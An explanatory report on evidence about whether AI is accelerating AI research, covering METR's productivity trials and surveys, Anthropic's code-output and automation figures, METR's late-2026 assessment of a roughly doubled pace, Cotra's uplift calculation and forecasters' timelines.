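Task times had also become a less useful measure. Developers who ran several agents at once often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with AI, such as more tests or documentation, which comparing times doesn't capture.

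*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. The overall speed-up in the trial was about 6%, and the correction raises it to about 20%. The author deliberately used values that lean towards high speed-ups and does not present 20% as a best guess. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially but gives no figure.

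METR (2026) also tried a method that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. It collected 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared that with the time staff spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures cover only tasks that people chose to give to Claude Code, so they have the opposite selection problem from the trial. They also depend on the model's guesses about how long the tasks would have taken without AI, since nobody did them that way.

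### Why self-reports mislead

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast (METR, 2026). Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the *value* they produced were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

The two answers differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week on core research, which AI doesn't speed up, and 20 hours using AI to build dashboards that would have taken 160 hours by hand. Doing the same work without AI would take 180 hours, so the researcher seems to be 4.5 times as fast. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the dashboards and done 40 hours of core research. If the dashboards are worth as much as 30 hours of core research, the week with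 AI is worth 50 hours of core research, 25% more than the week without it.

Value is the better measure of research output, but it is harder to estimate. METR asked respondents how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their employer would need to hire to replace them. METR expected higher answers to the second question, because several people would have to coordinate, but did not clearly find this. It looked closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

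METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who find AI useful may have been more likely to answer.

Respondents put their uplift at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with METR's trial, which was measuring a slowdown at that time, though among different people doing different work. If respondents exaggerate by a similar amount each year, the trend may be more reliable than any single figure. The trend also determines whether progress keeps accelerating, and respondents expected a smaller proportional rise in the second year than in the first.

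Anthropic's staff reported larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work, such as dashboards, that they wouldn't have done without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

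Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what a fourfold productivity gain would mean if taken literally. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour without burning out. Someone who remembers an agent finishing a three-day job in an afternoon might answer "four times" without believing a claim that strong.

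Anthropic's earlier surveys were weaker still, with fewer than 20 respondents each. METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and criticised the sample size, framing and coarse answer options of the report's survey. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model being assessed posed very little risk from automated research, but thought the survey provided little evidence for that.

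Even large self-reported productivity gains lead to smaller gains in AI progress. In the illustration, multiplying labour output by 1.4 to 2 makes overall progress 8% to 17% faster. If Anthropic's staff really did produce four times as much, algorithms would improve twice as fast and overall progress would be about 42% faster.

### What eight times as much code means

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it measures only quantity. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would not have spent four years of an engineer's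 time on them.

Kwa nevertheless argues that the figure implies researcher output more than doubled. Under the simple formula, researchers who kept doing the same mix of coding and other work could at most double their code output, because the other half of the job would hold them back. Code output at Anthropic rose eightfold, so people must have changed how they worked.

Kwa assumes that they changed it sensibly, spending more time on code only where that helped their research. In the standard economic model for this, called Cobb-Douglas, the gain is

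labour output = *M*^*s*

where *M* is the rise in code output and *s* is the share of time that went to coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and *s* = 0.5, the gain is √8, or about 2.83.

The estimated rise in researcher output barely depends on how well extra code can replace other kinds of research work. If it is a poor replacement, researchers move to other tasks and spend only 17% of their time coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster to explain the extra code. If it is a good replacement, they spend 83% of their time coding, and a speed-up of less than fivefold is enough. Output rises by a factor of 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second.

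Two other factors lower the estimate. AI probably helps most with less important code, which reduces the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the interval was wide. If Anthropic's line counts are inflated to the same extent, the real increase in code output is about 4.4-fold and the gain in researcher output is between 1.84 and 2.08.

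Kwa doubts that padding explains much of the recent rise in Anthropic's code output per person. That output was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It reached 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that, and the newer models do not seem to write much wordier code. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

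The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people spend their time sensibly. Kwa acknowledges that writing code with AI can be fun, and that METR staff generate plenty of barely useful code, such as a web page mapping the dependencies between a project's tasks. When an extra thousand lines take almost no effort to produce, the amount of code is a poor guide to its value.

If each doubling of code raised research output by only 20%, an eightfold increase in code (three doublings) would raise output about 1.7-fold, well below Kwa's estimate. Kwa notes that Anthropic's internal data could settle at least part of the question.

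Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress is consistent with Kwa's estimate. Under Greenblatt's weights, a 2.83-fold gain in researcher output makes research and development as a whole 1.77 times as fast. In the more cautious illustration, which also accounts for training compute, Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 corresponds to overall progress that is about 25% faster.

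### How much work and compute companies give to AI

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a different measure, the share of its AI R&D that Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this measure as a way for the public to follow how much AI contributes to building its own successors.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does a meaningful share of a task under close human guidance. At level 4, a person gives a broad instruction and monitors the AI while it does most of the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic applied the scale. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories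 at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) points out that these figures describe how Anthropic divides and supervises work, not whether Claude is as good at research as people. Anthropic calls the index an early-stage tool, and an obvious weakness is that the index relies on Claude to rate its own role.

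The index doesn't translate directly into a speed-up either. Suppose the 26% corresponded to 26% of the hours that people used to work, and Claude now did all of that work with no human time. Researchers could then spend all their hours on the remaining 74%, and output would rise by a factor of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. Help with the level 3 work would raise it further, and time spent monitoring Claude would lower it. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is therefore a big change in how people at Anthropic work, but it could mean only a modest change in how much research they finish.

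OpenAI's main usage figure is a hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute going to internal coding in the first half of 2026. That share must have started at 1% or less, because it cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI did not publish the share itself, so the current level could be 2% or 50%.

Cunningham and colleagues take the rise as a sign that AI has become far more valuable to OpenAI's research, since the company could have used those chips for something else. That is reasonable, but it also means that coding agents take up compute that other work could use, which measures of individual productivity ignore. If agents took 20% of the compute that used to go to experiments, the square-root rule would give √(1.78 × 0.8), or about 1.19, instead of 1.33, and overall progress would be 8% faster instead of 14%.

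Agents can also free up compute. OpenAI said in its GPT-5.6 announcement that a version of the model launched and monitored a training process whose results made text generation more than 15% more efficient. The same chips could then run more agents. This is better evidence of AI improving AI than a count of chips or lines of code, because it is a finished improvement of a stated size. But OpenAI chose which example to publish, and did not say how many similar improvements its staff would have found anyway.

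### Whether discoveries are coming faster

If AI has made researchers much more productive, discoveries should be arriving faster. Counting published papers is one way to check. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that the number of papers on a large public research archive had grown fastest in AI. But the papers did not seem to contain more results, measured by figures, tables and theorems. Output per author had risen since late 2022, though mostly because papers had more coauthors.

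METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts discoveries directly. In August, METR used AI agents to gather every public data series they could find and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. METR audited the data but expects some mistakes remain.

The clearest acceleration was in software security. People reported nine vulnerabilities in the file-transfer tool cURL in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the count rose from six to 39 by early August. AI probably found many of these. In cURL, 15 of the 36 reports showed some sign of AI involvement, although 12 of those described low-severity flaws. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers used grew much more slowly, but attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

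METR thought progress in mathematics had probably sped up, but had trouble measuring it. The number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but that doesn't necessarily mean more important results. Many more problems were solved that autumn, after the study.

METR found no clear acceleration in the field that matters most for AI progress, which is making algorithms more efficient. It followed seven long-running measures of this:

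- **NanoGPT:** People compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. AI had received credit for five improvements, which made up a fairly small share of the total. Progress had been steadier since September 2025, and METR suspects that some people may have used AI without saying so.
- **CIFAR-10:** The task is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.
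- **Stockfish:** This chess program has been gaining about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware. A language model had received credit for a single change, which made the program 0.6% faster.
- **Compression and optimization:** The record for compressing a large sample of Wikipedia had not moved since October 2023. Two measures of progress on a common type of planning problem also showed no speed-up, though one of them comes out only once a year.
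- **Matrix multiplication:** The best known exponent had fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010, and people had made every improvement.

The last of these was out of date within months. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered the exponent from about 2.371 to 2.25, roughly 50 times the reduction of the previous 15 years. The result has little effect on training today's models, but it shows that progress can jump suddenly after years of little change, so METR's August findings are weak evidence about what AI can do for algorithms now.

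METR was puzzled that the other series hadn't moved, because researchers had reported in January that a simple model with very little computing power could improve on the best known results for five optimization problems. It suggests that people may have spent far more on using AI to look for security flaws than to improve chess programs, and that some fields may be harder for AI or harder to track.

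Another possibility is that the acceleration is happening where outsiders can't see it. A company that finds a security flaw in someone else's software usually has to report it, but one that finds a cheaper way to train a model has good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic has also limited how much its Claude Fable 5 model will help outsiders develop frontier language models, so people working on public algorithms may have weaker AI help than the company's own researchers.

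## The evidence from inside Anthropic: a doubled rate and its causes

AI companies keep most of their improvements secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how fast the companies make them. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's private data to find out. On November 5 it reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The public evidence that the pace increased is much better than the evidence that AI caused the increase.

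### What METR could see and publish

METR sent a small team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, to Anthropic for eleven weeks ending on October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed them measurements from separate stages of training, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

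METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had talked to Anthropic about a job and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

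Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose the removals. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of what it saw but could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

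Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain.

### A steeper line

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so the team may not have been unanimous.

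The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses Epoch AI's method with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The forum writer dprkay replotted METR's graph and estimates the new trend at about 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

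That interval is for one way of doing the analysis. When METR varied its choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its scores suggested, in which case 1.9 is probably too high, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of an earlier Anthropic model, suggests the opposite may be true, and that Anthropic may optimize more for its internal benchmarks and so get higher scores than Epoch AI's tests would give. Outsiders can't check this because they don't have the internal benchmarks.

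Including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Adding the internal models made that argument harder to sustain. They belong in the estimate because a company's newest models are the best evidence about its current pace. But two of them add little information. They have the same dates as public models, and dprkay takes them to be other versions of those models. They differ from the public versions by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress.

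A single jump can look like a lasting change of pace. Suppose Anthropic's models kept gaining 15 points a year, and one unusually good model halfway through the year added an extra nine points at once. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year would rise about 28.5 points a year, 1.9 times the old pace, but progress would then return to 15 points a year.

Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for such a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests the model may have been larger than the usual trend in training compute would predict. If so, later models might return to a slower pace. METR argues against attributing the whole acceleration to one jump, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. When dprkay fitted a jump together with a change of slope, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten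 weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gave a ratio of 1.69. Even allowing for a jump, these results suggest some lasting acceleration, though less than a doubling.

The dividing date of October 2025 makes AI an unlikely explanation for the whole of the initial rise. If AI models caused the acceleration, it should appear some time after those models became available, because researchers need time to learn to use them and training the next model takes months. A change in October 2025 would therefore have to come largely from models of mid-2025, when METR's trial had only recently found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, although those programmers worked on different projects. In dprkay's view, the acceleration was more like 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and reached twofold only recently.

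News coverage tended to omit that the finding was restricted to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. METR considers the link between its figures and broader real-world ability uncertain, and warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on public models, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

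### Whether AI is the cause

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025, so the 80% applies to the pace in autumn 2026, not the whole year.

If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. If the causes' effects multiply instead of adding, the figure is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7.

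Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. The remaining public evidence is circumstantial. Anthropic's staff produce far more code than they used to, and Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI R&D by Anthropic's own index. Tom's Hardware describes an internal test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. These results show that Claude has become much more useful for research engineering, but a 52-fold speed-up on a test does not mean Anthropic trains its models 52 times as fast.

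Some of the researchers METR interviewed credited factors other than AI. By dprkay's count, one of the eleven researchers METR quotes named hiring as the biggest factor, and another named it as one of the two biggest. Anthropic redacted one researcher's preferred explanation, so readers know only that it isn't AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". If AI caused most of the acceleration, it must have done so mainly by making people faster.

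The best-developed rival explanation is nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. Anthropic's change of pace is also visible in Epoch AI's public index, even without unreleased models. METR's account is more complicated because it requires that other factors contributed much of the rise at first and that AI has largely replaced them since. That could happen if the easy gains from a new training method ran out just as AI became more useful. But OpenAI's models have kept improving at their faster pace since 2024, so a similar change at Anthropic could easily have lasted a year without help from AI.

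METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and on compute for each type of training, which are needed to test nostalgebraist's explanation, and it still gave AI most of the credit. Its guess therefore deserves more weight than an outsider's. However, the public evidence does little to rule out the reinforcement learning explanation.

### The August risk report and the share offering

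Anthropic had made a weaker claim in the public version of its August 2026 risk report, where it said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also lowered its confidence in that assessment because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate.

METR read a private version of the same report, which according to Brinsa gave a central estimate of just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

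The public wording was defensible. Anthropic was comparing its research with what the same staff could do without AI, whereas METR's doubling compares the company's progress with its own past. METR also estimates AI's contribution to that doubling at 1.7 or 1.8, which is below two. But a reader of the August report could not tell whether "not yet" meant 1.2 or 1.97, and the difference matters because the company's safety threshold is a doubling.

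In its review of the risk report, published alongside the main assessment, METR judged that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk but had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high. METR (2026) had been more critical of the February risk report, which left out the possibility that AI R&D could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in that report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own evaluations.

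In the first week of November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already had. The measured figure of 1.9 is consistent with both views, because its interval includes values above and below two. Anthropic's policy also lets it count a doubling it expects but has not yet observed.

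A company about to sell shares benefits if investors think its products are improving ever faster. Tom's Hardware pointed out in June that Anthropic's figures on code were self-reported and unaudited, and came days after the company filed to go public. METR's assessment is better evidence because METR took no payment and did its own analysis, though Anthropic supplied the data, built most of the benchmarks and decided what readers could see.

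Not all of the company's incentives favour exaggeration, because reaching the threshold brings extra obligations under its own policy and probably more attention from regulators. Anthropic's public statement in August was also more cautious than its private one. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern.

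### Cotra's calculation

Cotra takes METR's conclusions and works out how much faster AI must have made Anthropic's researchers. The argument has three steps.

1. Training compute has kept growing at about its old rate, so better algorithms must account for all the extra progress. To double the overall pace, they would have to arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.
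2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and experiment compute has not grown faster, labour output has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the required uplift has grown further, perhaps to about tenfold.

A tenfold uplift means that each researcher does ten days' work in one day. This is a larger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, which would get less than ten times as much valuable work done. Cotra describes the figure as very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold.

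The result depends heavily on METR's estimates. As in the earlier illustration, the table assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples and training compute grows 4.5-fold every year. It leaves out Cotra's third step.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Share of the increase due to AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 3.4 | 11 |
| 2 | 80% | 2.9 | 8.4 |
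| 2 | 50% | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 80% | 4.8 | 23 |

METR would not be surprised by an overall pace of either 1.3 or 3, and the required uplift differs about ninefold between those two values. Under METR's lower estimate, which is based on models from all developers, the required uplift would be only about three.

The separate allowance for training compute in the first step also makes a large difference. Under Kwa's method, which leaves it out, AI would have to raise labour output a little less than threefold, rather than more than eightfold, to make progress 1.8 times as fast. Cotra's version seems better suited to METR's index, which measures the models themselves and so reflects training compute as well as better algorithms.

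The second step gives labour and experiments equal weight, which is a convenient assumption. If labour had only a third of the weight, it would take a 24-fold uplift to make algorithms arrive 2.9 times as fast. Hardly anyone at Anthropic seems to claim that much, so someone who thinks experiments matter more than labour should probably doubt that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

The third step may be too mild. In the worked case from the theory of self-sustaining acceleration with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, making algorithms improve three times as fast requires about a sixfold uplift at first, about 16-fold after six months and 39-fold after a year. At least with those values, AI is therefore very unlikely to have been the main cause ever since October 2025. METR's view that other factors mattered at first avoids this problem, as long as AI became the main cause only in the past few months.

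Cotra's comparison with staff reports is weak support, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In the spring, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's staff were working even four times as fast in the sense Cotra means. Kwa's central estimate, based on code output up to the middle of the year, was 2.5. Uplift might have risen fourfold in the few months since then, but the gap could also mean that METR gave AI too much credit. A sceptic could therefore use the lower estimates to dispute METR's attribution, from which Cotra infers a large uplift.

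### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

If AI has made researchers ten times as fast, the models they build should speed them up even more. Cotra argues that naively extrapolating this compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

A simple calculation shows how a doubling could lead there so quickly. Suppose every equal gain in capability multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor, and the pace doubled over the past twelve months. It would double again in the next six months, again in the following three, and so on, so all the later doublings would fit into one more year. In practice something would stop the process, but models could improve enormously before it did.

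This requires the pace to have been rising throughout the past year. In the calculation, the pace doubles only by the end of the first twelve months, so it averages about 1.4 times the old pace over that period. METR's figure of 1.9 is an average for the whole period since October 2025, which fits better with a sudden rise in late 2025 followed by a steady pace. If that is what happened, extending the trend gives another year at twice the old pace, which is fast but far from an explosion.

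There are better reasons to expect compounding than the index alone. AI's share of the work at Anthropic has risen quickly, and METR saw nothing obvious that would stop the pace from rising again in the coming year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis, so readers can't see which bottlenecks METR considered. One forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If AI's contribution grew that quickly, the feedback loop could have strengthened while the total pace stayed steady, with AI replacing gains from other sources. But the case for compounding would then depend on how much of the progress is attributed to AI, which readers can't check.

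Even an accelerating pace would not show that the acceleration was self-sustaining. Training compute and staff were still growing, and a company with more of both can speed up without a strong feedback loop.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September that the feedback loop was not yet self-sustaining, because their estimated boost of 9% per ECI point was below the 15% needed. METR's doubling doesn't contradict that conclusion. If AI gave Anthropic's researchers no uplift in October 2025 and a tenfold uplift a year later, while the company's index rose by 29 points, the uplift would have grown by about 8% per point. The comparison is rough, because points on the two indexes may not be the same size, but it shows that a very large uplift can coexist with a loop too weak to sustain itself.

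The average could also hide a recent change. If nearly all of the tenfold increase had come during the last ten points, the increase over those points would average about 26% a point. Lifland and colleagues argue that each point has added more than the one before. Repeating METR's assessment in 2027 could test this by showing whether the pace had risen again and whether staff and compute had grown enough to explain the rise.

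### What OpenAI's data add

If AI is the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, other companies with similar models should be speeding up too. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, and that agents were meaningfully speeding up research. OpenAI cautioned that the overall pace of progress would probably not rise as fast as those measures. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reported that the company's agents did three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers.

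Three days of agent work can add much less than three days of a researcher's work. The agents may do tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, and people still have to choose the ideas and judge the results. OpenAI said in its September report that people still decided which results to pursue and when to scale up a system.

OpenAI published more data on November 18 in a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), which covers the use of agents, the number of experiments and an OpenAI version of the ECI. The forum writer Grendel1209 argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) that these data count against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of coding tools had grown about tenfold since July, and code per contributor had risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. OpenAI's newest models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly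 doubled progress at Anthropic, Grendel1209 would expect OpenAI to show a large gain too.

The flat number of experiments is evidence that more agent activity does not automatically produce more research. But it doesn't refute Cotra's calculation, which already assumes that experiment compute has not grown faster. The extra labour therefore has to make each experiment more valuable, for example through better designs or fewer bugs, and a count of experiments would not measure that. OpenAI may also use its agents differently, or be some months behind.

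Naam uses internal data from both OpenAI and Google, and finds that models succeed reliably only on much shorter tasks than benchmark trends would suggest. This fits METR's warning about well-specified tasks. The finding is weaker evidence on whether research is speeding up, since an agent that can reliably do only short tasks may still save a researcher many hours a week. Neither company has given an outside group the access to its research data needed for a direct comparison with METR's estimate for Anthropic.

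### How forecasters responded

METR's estimate surprised several careful forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Less than three months before the report, even the AI Futures Model's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 times by November at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this pace is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

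They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they checked that forecast with several simpler methods:

- Extending the growth in staff's self-reported uplift gives mid-2028.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's R&D at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Extending the rise in uplift per ECI point gives December 2027 if the self-reports are accurate, or July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help until twelve months ago.

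According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd also extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use data from the same company, and several use the same self-reports. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their uplift, or Claude's estimates of its own role in the research are too high, more than one forecast will be too early.

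Lifland and colleagues reached no strong conclusion about why their model had missed the acceleration. The model may have underestimated AI's usefulness, and METR's figure may also be too high. A forecaster who considered 1.7 very unlikely in August should give the second explanation some weight, since METR itself would not be surprised by an overall pace of 1.3.

Mowshowitz changed his forecasts only slightly, because company insiders had been warning of short timelines for months and Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September. He thinks Congress should ask to see the unredacted report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally across the whole industry and then under an international agreement.
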